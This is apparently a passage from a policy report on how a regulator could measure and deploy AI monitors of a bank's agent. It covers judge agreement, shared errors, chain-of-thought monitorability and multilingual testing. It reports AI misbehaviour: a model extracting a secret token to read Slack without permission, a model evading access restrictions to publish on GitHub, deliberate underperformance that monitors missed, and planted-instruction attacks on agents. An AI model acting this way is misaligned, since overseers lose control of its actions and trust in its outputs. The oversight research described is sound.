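The bank's agent handles about 150,000 applications a month. At the rates in the table, this one agent would keep more than two reviewers busy if the bank used only the first check, but using both checks would leave about 33 hours of work.

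A regulator could estimate a monitor's precision from the decisions of human reviewers. Sensitivity is much harder to measure in real use, because someone has to find the violations that the monitor missed. In the example, the first check leaves one violation in roughly every 9,900 unflagged interactions. Researchers therefore usually either ask people to grade a small set of traces or plant violations themselves and count how many the monitor catches.

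### Agreement with human experts

*ClawTrack* (2026), *iPrefBench* (2026), *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), *iOSWorld* (2026) and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) compared LLM judges with people.

| Study | What people graded | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawTrack* | 50 turns by agents, on four qualities | κ = 0.85 |
| *iPrefBench* | 100 traces from phone agents | κ = 0.89 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | 117 traces, on six qualities | α = 0.73 on one set, 0.67 on another |
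| *iOSWorld* | 128 traces from a phone agent | r = 0.85 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Agents' conversations with simulated users | κ = 0.84 to 0.92 |

Krippendorff's α, like Cohen's κ, corrects for chance agreement. The correlation r measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Two of the studies also compared people with each other and got similar figures: 0.87 in *ClawTrack*, and 0.70 and 0.67 on the two sets in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*.

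In *ClawTrack*, the judge agreed most closely with the experts on whether an agent was pursuing the right goal. It did slightly worse on whether the agent had verified its results well enough, which is more a matter of opinion. A judge of the bank's agent would probably be better at noticing that the agent never asked for a second document than at deciding whether it had been careful enough with the first.

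Judges showed little sign of being consistently too lenient. *iOSWorld* found 148 disagreements between people and its judge, which was too lenient in 79 and too strict in 69.

These results may be better than a regulator would get. The researchers used small samples to validate judges they had set up for their own benchmarks. Most of the tasks were everyday ones, not decisions governed by a country's law. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the judge had notes on what the agent should achieve in each case, which an examiner would rarely have for a real application. The study also counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which can only have raised the judge's score.

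A monitor that usually agrees with people can still make many errors when it reviews a large number of interactions. The judge in *iPrefBench* agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria. A monitor that disagreed with examiners on 4.3% of a million interactions would disagree 43,000 times, while the example above had only 1,000 violations.

A high rate of agreement can also mean very little when most cases get the same verdict. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with an automatic rule on 1,917 traces, using each to check whether the agent's answer was supported by what its tools had returned. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. Two unrelated checks with those rates would agree about 75% of the time because both reject most answers. The totals imply that only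 about 2.5% of the answers passed both checks.

That comparison cannot show whether the judge or the rule was more accurate. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts label more than 1,300 traces from web agents and found that fixed rules rejected many runs the experts considered successful. It also tested 12 LLM judges and found that giving a judge a simpler version of the trace could improve its agreement with the experts.

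Long traces are especially difficult to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that an agent using a computer may take hundreds of steps, and that a judge has to work out what each step was for and whether it helped. Checking only the final result is easier, but would miss an agent that reached the right result by forbidden means. The bank's agent takes only a few steps per application, so its traces should be easier to follow.

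### Detecting planted violations

Luong and Sanyal's planted faults mainly tested whether scenarios could make a faulty agent misbehave. OpenAI has tested whether a monitor notices misbehaviour that has definitely happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the company told its own model, Astra, to do something wrong and then ran its own monitors on the record, after removing the instruction. No outside body produced these figures:

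| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Share the monitor caught |
|---|---|
| Break into a decoy storage service | 100% |
| Secretly solve a maths problem during other work | 100% |
| Do badly on coding tasks on purpose | Less than 50% |
| Do badly on multiple-choice questions on purpose | Close to zero |

A break-in is obvious from the agent's actions, but a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. The monitors also differed, since the one in the maths test had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, while the last two rows come from the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. At the bank, a monitor should easily notice that the agent opened an account without checking the identity register, but it might never notice that the agent read blurred photographs from one province less carefully than those from the capital.

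A more sensitive monitor may also raise more false alarms. In tests where Astra had to sabotage copies of OpenAI's own services, a monitor that read the full trace caught nearly every case, but OpenAI had set it up with little concern for false alarms. The company's working system has to rank alerts by urgency so that staff can respond, and it did not always give the sabotage its highest priority.

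AI systems can sometimes evade monitors, particularly when someone instructs them to, so a monitor that is good at detecting ordinary violations may be much worse at detecting deliberately concealed ones.

### What OpenAI reports about its own agents

Tests with planted violations show little about how many alerts a monitor raises during ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generate a new one, and used a language model to simulate their tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated the results for severity from 0 to 4.

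The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, although nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed this. A person still has to decide whether that was a violation or what the user would have wanted.

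These figures count flags rather than confirmed violations, so they do not measure the monitor's precision or sensitivity. The number of flags could have fallen because Astra behaves better, because its misbehaviour is harder to spot, or both. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra also wrote about being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the difference in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model did so.

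The figures show why a monitor needs to rank its alerts. Astra received flags of severity 1 or 2 on about 7,400 tasks (13.6%). At that rate, the bank's agent would trigger about 680 minor flags a day, and a regulator's examiners would have to ignore nearly all of them.

Level 4, the most serious level on OpenAI's monitor, is for actions that form part of a broader plan to misbehave. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned this level only by mistake or in artificial tests, so its precision at Level 4 in real use has been zero so far. This doesn't mean the monitor is bad, because until such behavior occurs in real use, every Level 4 alarm there will be false.

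OpenAI has also tried a monitor on a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that earlier tests had missed. In one case, the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model got past restrictions on outside access and published them on GitHub, a public website for code. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can look unacceptable together. The monitor can stop the work and ask the user to review it.

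When OpenAI replayed "a small set" of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gave no counts. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. An outsider might have rated that as more serious. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but this is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected it.

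### When monitors share blind spots

The second check in the staffing example is useful only if it can recognise the first check's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

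This has the same form as Cohen's κ, but the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and higher values mean they make more similar mistakes.

CAPA is simple to calculate for monitors that only answer yes or no. Suppose two monitors are each right in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they should agree on 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 96%, CAPA is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78. Out of every 100 cases, each monitor gets 10 wrong, and 8 of those are the same cases. A regulator who bought the second monitor to catch the first one's errors would catch only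 two of the ten.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice responses to measure similarity, and had nine judges mark the free-text responses as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84.

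Part of that could be because the models most similar to an accurate judge are accurate themselves. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was lower but still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice test.

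One cause of error is that a judge will mark a model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially those from the judge's own provider.

Choosing a different company's model may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used older models and exam questions, and it did not prove that similarity itself causes the favouritism.

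Later tests have produced similar results for panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one followed from the other. Each pair also had labels from 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, all nine judges were wrong together on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel.

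*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, or 2.9 on a set of safety questions. Neither study used agent traces, so the exact numbers may not apply to monitors, but a regulator should not treat agreement among three models as three separate opinions.

Combining different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with models built to return verdicts. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. If the second check in the staffing example removed half of the false alerts instead of 95%, about 5,800 alerts a month would remain, with a precision of 14%. The regulator would then need eight reviewers instead of two.

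A model that monitors its own work might be even less reliable. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines whether models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. It warns that if this happens mainly when the model really has just taken the action, tests on stored traces will overstate how reliable such monitors are.

A regulator could check for shared errors by running the bank's model and the monitor's model on cases with known answers and comparing their mistakes. A hundred old traces would be enough for a routine check after an update, but this comparison needs more. A model that is right 90% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in a hundred cases, which is too few to estimate the overlap well.

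### What the chain of thought adds

Actions alone may not reveal why an agent did something. If the bank's agent refuses an application because of "incomplete documents", its chain of thought might reveal that the real reason was the applicant's surname.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from signals such as its chain of thought. This can fail because the relevant reasoning is missing or because the monitor cannot understand it. The chain of thought does not need to include steps the monitor can fill in itself, such as 2 × 2 = 4.

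OpenAI tests monitors in three ways. In the first, researchers change something in the agent's input and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the result. In the second, they check whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took to solve a problem. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the outcome, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

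At the bank, the first kind of test might compare 30 runs of an application with a provincial spelling against 30 runs with the standard one. If refusals rose from 10% with the standard spelling to 60% with the provincial one, the spelling would clearly matter, and researchers could check whether a monitor reading the chain of thought detected its influence.

Guan and colleagues found a flaw in their original method for such tests. When a change has no real effect, chance makes it look as if it had one about half the time. The monitor then gets a lower score for missing an effect that doesn't exist. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and the rest to score the monitor. One apparent fall in monitorability during training turned out to be this kind of noise.

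*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that OpenAI's score, g-mean², is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that a monitor does not flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. The first check in the staffing example would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, even though 92% of its alerts are false. A high score therefore does not mean that a regulator could handle the alerts.

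The outlook for monitoring the chain of thought has worsened. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described such monitoring as a promising but fragile opportunity that new training methods or model designs could remove. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning of several leading models was easy to follow and mostly complete. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

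According to the system card, the main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but not in a few tests. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared independent of that opinion. If the bank's agent did the same, it might refuse people because of their surnames while mentioning only their documents in its chain of thought.

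Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI cautions that some of this improvement came from quirks in the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra. For both models, monitors still did much better with access to the chain of thought than with access to actions alone.

Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated that without any written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought on 93% of samples, up from 48%, so the chain of thought may be a less reliable record of what the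 model is doing. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the relationship between this kind of control and monitorability varied by task.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that processes information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI says it is quite confident that this design is not the cause. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

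Other models may not show the same pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used OpenAI's public tests on an experimental model and found it about as monitorable as an ordinary model, despite its shorter chains of thought. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same tests and reported that Beam revealed its problem-solving steps as well as an open model of similar size. Such results let a bank or regulator consider monitorability when choosing a model.

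Outsiders often cannot read an agent's full chain of thought. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, the service for ordinary customers supplied only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Regulators should therefore design monitors that can work from only the agent's inputs, actions and results.

### How reviewers respond to alerts

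A monitor's accuracy also depends on the people who review its alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts routinely miss critical signals among many false alarms. The staffing example, with its precision of 8%, suggests why. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 92% of the time but would miss every violation the monitor had found.

Better precision creates the opposite danger, that reviewers will defer to the monitor. Psychologists call this automation bias. With the second check, 62% of alerts are right, and each arrives with a score and a plausible explanation. If reviewers accepted every alert, the regulator would make about 500 false findings a month.

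How often examiners would defer to an AI monitor is still unknown. Agreement between LLM judges and experts does not measure this, because the experts grade traces independently, while an examiner would already have seen the monitor's verdict. The cybersecurity evidence is about overload and does not show whether analysts accept wrong verdicts.

A regulator could measure how often its own reviewers defer to the monitor. It could take old cases that examiners have already settled, attach a wrong verdict from the monitor to some of them, and mix them in with the real alerts. If reviewers accepted 15 of 50 wrong verdicts, the human check would be failing on about 30% of such cases. The regulator could also have reviewers record their own decision on a sample of cases before they see the monitor's. This takes longer because they must read the trace without being told where to look, but a few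 dozen cases a month would add only a few hours of work.

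## Do monitors work in languages and places they were not built for?

AI monitors often work less well outside English, and sometimes so badly that their verdicts are of little use. In a 2025 test by government institutes, one LLM judge disagreed with human reviewers on 16% of fraud cases in English and 44% in Hindi. The gap varies widely between languages, though, and the models in that test are now old. Even a monitor that reads Hindi perfectly can misinterpret what it reads if it lacks knowledge of India.

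### Misread words, missed meanings and missing criteria

The simplest failure is misreading the language. In an example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a model's reply in Kiswahili began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the LLM judge marked it as not a refusal.

A monitor can also interpret the literal meaning of every word correctly and miss the local meaning. Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, explain that surnames in India often indicate caste. Agarwal and Goyal, for example, suggest the Baniya community. A judge without this information could review a hundred refusals of people with such names and detect no pattern. Coded insults cause the same problem. Suppose people in the capital call those from the bank's province "guests", implying that they don't belong. If a clerk called a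 customer a guest in a note and the agent then treated her with suspicion, the judge would probably interpret the word as polite.

Finally, even a monitor that processes Hindi perfectly may have criteria that omit a local harm. The American bias test mentioned earlier, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), covers nine kinds of bias but not caste. Criteria can also forbid something that local law allows. Canadian reviewers in Vij and colleagues' study pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant to elicit a violation of it no longer tested for one there.

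These failures need different fixes. A model that is better at Kiswahili might read the refusal correctly, but someone with local knowledge has to explain the surnames, and someone with authority has to decide that caste belongs in the criteria. Most statistics on monitors in other languages count all three kinds of failure together.

### Chat models in ten languages

An international network of AI safety institutes and similar government offices has run two joint tests that compared LLM judges with human reviewers. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part in both.

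Vij and colleagues report on the test of two chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model and people who knew the language both judged whether each reply was acceptable.

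The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% of cases or fewer. This order doesn't match the amount of text available for training, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

Low disagreement was easier to achieve because reviewers accepted most replies. Averaged across languages, they accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them only about 21% of the time.

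The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate what share of unacceptable replies the judge caught among 800 replies about privacy, intellectual property and crime. Reviewers found 111 unacceptable, and the judge caught 52 of those, or 47%. It raised no false alarms, so reviewing its alerts would not have revealed the 59 it missed. The judge and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability on only 7.4% of the 800 replies.

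The most common cause of disagreement was that the judge accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway. This had little to do with language. In one test prompt, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test required. The judge called the reply acceptable, but the human reviewer disagreed.

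Other errors did depend on language or place. Prompts that tried to trick the models produced the most disagreement in every language in which the institutes tested them, except English. The Cantonese reviewers found that the judge ignored regional context and sometimes treated information that looked private as secret when the authorities had deliberately made it public.

The true disagreement may have been higher than these figures. The Japanese team notes that reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have led some to agree with it.

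### Agents in nine languages

The second test is closer to what a monitor of the bank's agent would do. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the network gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi joined the list, while Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and they came in three kinds:

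- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- The request is harmless but risky if the agent is careless, such as sending a document to one of several people with the same name.

Two LLM judges then read each trace and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. One was a large closed model that its developer describes as multilingual, and the other was a smaller open model that officially supports only English. This time the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet, which may be one reason disagreement was higher than in the chat test.

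The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the reviewers, according to the teams responsible for the languages.

| Language | Fraud: larger judge | Fraud: smaller judge | Leaks: larger judge | Leaks: smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
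| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

Each percentage is based on roughly 150 cases, so chance alone could shift it by up to eight points. The differences between French, English and Korean therefore mean little, but the smaller judge's gap between English and Hindi is too large for chance to explain. That judge's developer supports neither French nor Korean, yet it did as well in both as in English, so a list of supported languages is a poor substitute for testing.

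The Mandarin figures need more caution. Seah and colleagues report overall disagreement of 15–36% for the larger judge and 23–41% for the smaller one, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These ranges exclude cases that the reviewers could not assess, such as an agent that crashed halfway. The Mandarin team says such cases partly explain its high rates for leaks, so it may have counted them as disagreements.

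In Hindi, the smaller judge disagreed with reviewers more often than a program that failed every trace without reading it would have. The judge disagreed on 44% of the fraud traces and 52% of the leak traces. The program would have disagreed on about 36% and 39%, the shares that reviewers passed. The larger judge was clearly better than such a program in Hindi. In Kiswahili, it was slightly better on fraud (30% disagreement against 32%) and worse on leaks (45% against 38%).

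Disagreement also depended on which agent the judges were checking. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the larger judge disagreed with reviewers on 19.5% of the stronger agent's traces and 40.3% of the weaker one's. The smaller judge disagreed on 22.1% and 53.2%, respectively. The weaker agent often switched to English or asked for more information instead of clearly refusing or complying. If the bank replaced its model, a regulator would need to measure the monitor's accuracy again, even if the language stayed the same.

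Averages can hide errors that cancel out. In the Japanese results for one agent, the judge was more lenient than people on traces with harmful requests, passing 58% when people passed 44%. It was stricter on traces with planted instructions, passing 29% when people passed 58%. The same pattern appeared in English, so better Japanese would not have fixed it. Judges were too lenient overall in most languages, although both judges were too strict in Mandarin.

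The agents' weaknesses can make a country look safer than it is. In Farsi, agents that went along with a harmful request often finished only part of it because they couldn't use the tools properly. The reviewers concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expect them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A monitor that detects few completed frauds in a low-resource language might detect many more after a routine model update.

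The Farsi team also tried Granite Guardian, a small safety filter that checks prompts before they reach a model. It flagged 100% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. The second figure equals 28 out of 29, and the test had 29 openly harmful requests of that kind, so the team probably left out the harmless ones. If so, the filter caught nearly all the harmful Farsi prompts in these two categories, but its false-positive rate is unknown, and a filter that flagged every Farsi sentence would have scored higher.

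Both tests are old by AI standards. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the chat test to February 2025, and the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates the agent test to July 2025. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. Current models may read Hindi and Kiswahili much better, which would reduce misreadings, but a judge might still miss partial compliance, as it did in English. Each result comes from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. The disagreement rates are therefore better evidence that a regulator must test its monitor in each language than of how any particular monitor would perform today.

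### Adapting a bias test to India

Tomar and colleagues' BharatBBQ shows how much work it takes to add a missing local harm to a test. Each item in the original BBQ describes a situation involving two people from different groups and asks about them. In half of the situations, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. If it names one of the people anyway, it may be relying on a stereotype.

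The Indian version took five steps:

1. **Checking the questions.** Tomar and colleagues went through BBQ's templates, the patterns that generate its questions. They dropped the race categories and 16 other templates, altered 20, kept 164 unchanged and wrote 139 new ones. They removed a question about Jewish greed, for example, and added 25 templates on caste.
2. **Having people review the new templates.** Two annotators familiar with Indian society checked whether each one captured the stereotype it was meant to test. They agreed closely (κ = 0.83).
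3. **Translating.** Software translated the English questions into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil, Assamese and Odia.
4. **Checking the translations.** Software translated each question back into English and compared it with the original. If the two differed too much, an annotator corrected the translation by hand.
5. **Devising a new measure of bias.** The existing score could miss the stereotypes that the test was looking for.

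Some of the stereotypes came from the public. An open online form brought 241 responses from across India, and the researchers used only stereotypes that at least three people had mentioned. They added others from earlier studies, then looked for reliable articles to confirm each one, which left 307. The finished test has 49,108 examples per language, or 392,864 in all.

The new measure matters because the old one can give a prejudiced model a perfect score. When the right answer is always "can't tell", the old bias score is

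BS = (S − N) / n

Here S is the number of times the model names the stereotyped group, N is the number of times it names the other group, and n is the number of questions. One new template concerns the stereotype that Baniyas are business-minded. Suppose a model gets 100 questions asking who is business-minded and 100 asking who isn't. It always names Mr Agarwal in the first set and Mr Sharma in the second. Then S and N are both 100, and the bias score is 0.

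The new stereotypical bias score adds up only the answers that fit the stereotype:

SBS = (S₁ + N₂) / n

S₁ is the number of times the model names the stereotyped group when asked who fits the stereotype, and N₂ is the number of times it names the other group when asked who doesn't. The same model now scores (100 + 100) / 200 = 1, the worst possible result. A model that answered "Agarwal" to every question would get a bias score of 1 but a stereotypical bias score of only 0.5.

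Tomar and colleagues tested five families of mostly small open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and the Indian model Sarvam. When the description contained the answer, all five families were most accurate in English. When it didn't, some models relied more on stereotypes in English than in Indian languages, perhaps because their English training text contained more of those stereotypes.

The models also generally scored as more biased on the English part of BharatBBQ than on the original BBQ. Llama's bias score for disability, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.33. Both tests were in English, so translation can't be the reason. Indian stereotypes may not be the main reason either, because 21 of the 25 disability templates came from BBQ unchanged. Tomar and colleagues also added more ways of naming the groups and of saying "unknown", which could have affected the scores. The caste questions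 are better evidence for local adaptation because BBQ had no equivalent.

Other evaluators can now reuse this work at much lower cost. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes BharatBBQ in a broader set of tests of language models for India. Its version has 13 categories, as the original does, but some are different. For example, it includes tribal community, linguistic group and urban or rural identity, but not sexual orientation. A regulator who requires banks to use "BharatBBQ" should therefore specify the version.

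BharatBBQ tests how a model answers questions, not how the bank's agent treats customers or how well a monitor spots unfairness. But a regulator could run it on the monitor's model to look for biases that might affect the monitor's verdicts, and could use surnames from the test in paired probes of the bank's agent.

### Asking people who know the harm

Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society organisation, relied more on people affected by the harms it wanted to test for. According to Dias, it brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities. They adapted prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and wrote others from scratch. This produced about 1,000 prompts, all reviewed and translated by people.

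Tattle started partly from AILuminate, which also supplied 400 of the prompts in the institutes' chat test. The institutes mostly translated those prompts, whereas Tattle also looked for what they lacked. Tattle's method is better suited to finding coded insults, because a social worker may have heard insults that a translator wouldn't think to add. Dias describes how Tattle made the prompts but gives no figures on whether they exposed more failures than translated ones.

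WITNESS, a human rights organisation, took a similar approach to AI detection tools, which try to establish whether AI made or altered a picture, recording or text. These tools can fail on poor-quality files, on files that several people have altered in turn, and on languages or settings their developers did not test. WITNESS consulted fact-checkers, journalists and human rights defenders and arrived at six criteria. For a tool that checks the bank's identity-card photographs for AI forgeries, they might lead to these questions:

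| Criterion | Question about the tool |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | Can staff adjust it for cards from different provinces? |
| Transparency and explainability | Does it give a reason that an examiner can check? |
| Accessibility | Can a small office afford it and use it? |
| Fairness | Does it wrongly flag some groups of customers more than others? |
| Durability | Will it still work when forgers change their methods? |
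| Integration with other verification | Does a doubtful result reach a clerk who can ask for the original card? |

Most of these questions would apply to any monitor. They help a regulator buying one, because a supplier could advertise high accuracy on sharp photographs while the bank's customers use cheap phones in bad light. The criteria do not include a minimum accuracy, so the regulator would still have to set one and test the tool on local photographs.

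### Translating first or testing locally

The cheapest remedy for a monitor that works poorly in Hindi is to translate each trace into English before judging it. In the earlier two-stage example, the judge read 2% of traffic and the whole monitor added 1% to the cost of running the agent. If translating a trace cost as much as judging it, the total would rise to 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.5%. Nothing would need to be built for Hindi, provided the cheap first check already worked in it.

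Translation can, however, destroy the evidence. If software turned both spellings of a provincial surname into the same English one, the judge would not see why the bank's agent had refused the customer. Similarly, in Seah and colleagues' test, one agent translated the names in a Hindi task into English, and a tool that needed exact matches then failed. The other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. Translation also doesn't help with coded insults such as "guest", which remains a compliment in English, or with criteria that leave out caste.

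The joint tests give some idea of how reliable the translations would be. The Hindi team found that machine translation still needed a lot of human correction after several rounds of improved instructions. Software translating into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin instead. These translations were from English, but a monitor would need translations into English, which could be easier or harder. The judges read the traces in their original languages, so the tests do not show whether translating the traces first would have made the judgments more accurate.

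One compromise is to write the monitor's criteria in English and leave the trace in its original language. Tomar and colleagues found that the models they tested were at least as accurate with English instructions as with instructions in the language of the question. Those models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging traces, but a regulator could try this at almost no cost.

Local test sets take more work because people have to review the traces. If two examiners each reviewed 300 traces at 10 minutes per trace, a set for one language would take 100 hours. Doing this for India's 22 official languages would take 2,200 hours, and India has more than 120 languages. Dias gives estimates of about 1,200 languages for Southeast Asia and between 1,500 and 3,000 for Africa. Together, the two joint tests covered eleven languages, and Kiswahili was the only one native to Africa.

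No regulator could build a test for every language, but a financial regulator could start with the languages that most of the banks' customers use, then add any whose speakers are refused unusually often. It could also reuse much of the test material across languages. For example, the Hindi team adapted Kenyan fraud tasks by replacing the mobile payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, a rough equivalent in India.

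A local test set is also the only way to find out whether translation works. The regulator could run the judge on the same 300 traces twice, once in the original language and once in English, and compare both results with the examiners' verdicts. If the judge caught nearly as many violations as the examiners in the translated Hindi traces but missed half of them in the translated Odia ones, the regulator could keep translating Hindi and have people review the Odia traces. The 100 hours are therefore a better first investment than a more expensive model, because without them the regulator couldn't tell whether the new model was an improvement.

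### The multilingual commitment made in New Delhi

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a pledge to strengthen evaluations across languages and uses. Rebecca Finlay welcomed it at Partnership on AI's session, along with another pledge on sharing data about how people use AI. In Digital Watch's transcript, she mentions no deadline, number of languages or level of accuracy for judging whether the evaluation pledge has succeeded.

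A developer could honour such a pledge by testing its chat models in more languages without testing an LLM judge. Regulators who want to use monitors would benefit more if developers published their judges' sensitivity and false-positive rates on agents' traces in each language, along with the traces, so that local reviewers could dispute the results.

Even that would let developers choose which harms to cover. According to Digital Watch's summary, Vukosi Marivate criticised the idea that a company could test a system once and then comply everywhere, because a single test could overlook local languages and policymakers' capacity. For example, a monitor at an Indian bank could pass the same test as a monitor at a bank in Singapore and still have no criterion for caste.

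## Who would run the monitor, and where would its data come from?

Whoever runs a monitor chooses its criteria, sees its findings first and may be free to ignore them. Any of five organizations could run a monitor of the bank's agent: the company that developed the language model, the bank itself, an assessor the bank hires, the national regulator, or a service that several countries share.

| Operator | Data it sees | Who pays | Independence from the bank | What it can compel |
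|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model receives and writes, for all its customers | The developer | Separate company, but the bank is its customer and the model its product | Nothing by law; it can change the model or cut the bank off |
| Deploying organisation (the bank) | The whole trace and the customer's file | The bank | None | Changes to its own agent |
| Commercial assessor | What its client shows it | Usually the client | Separate company, but it wants to be hired again | Nothing |
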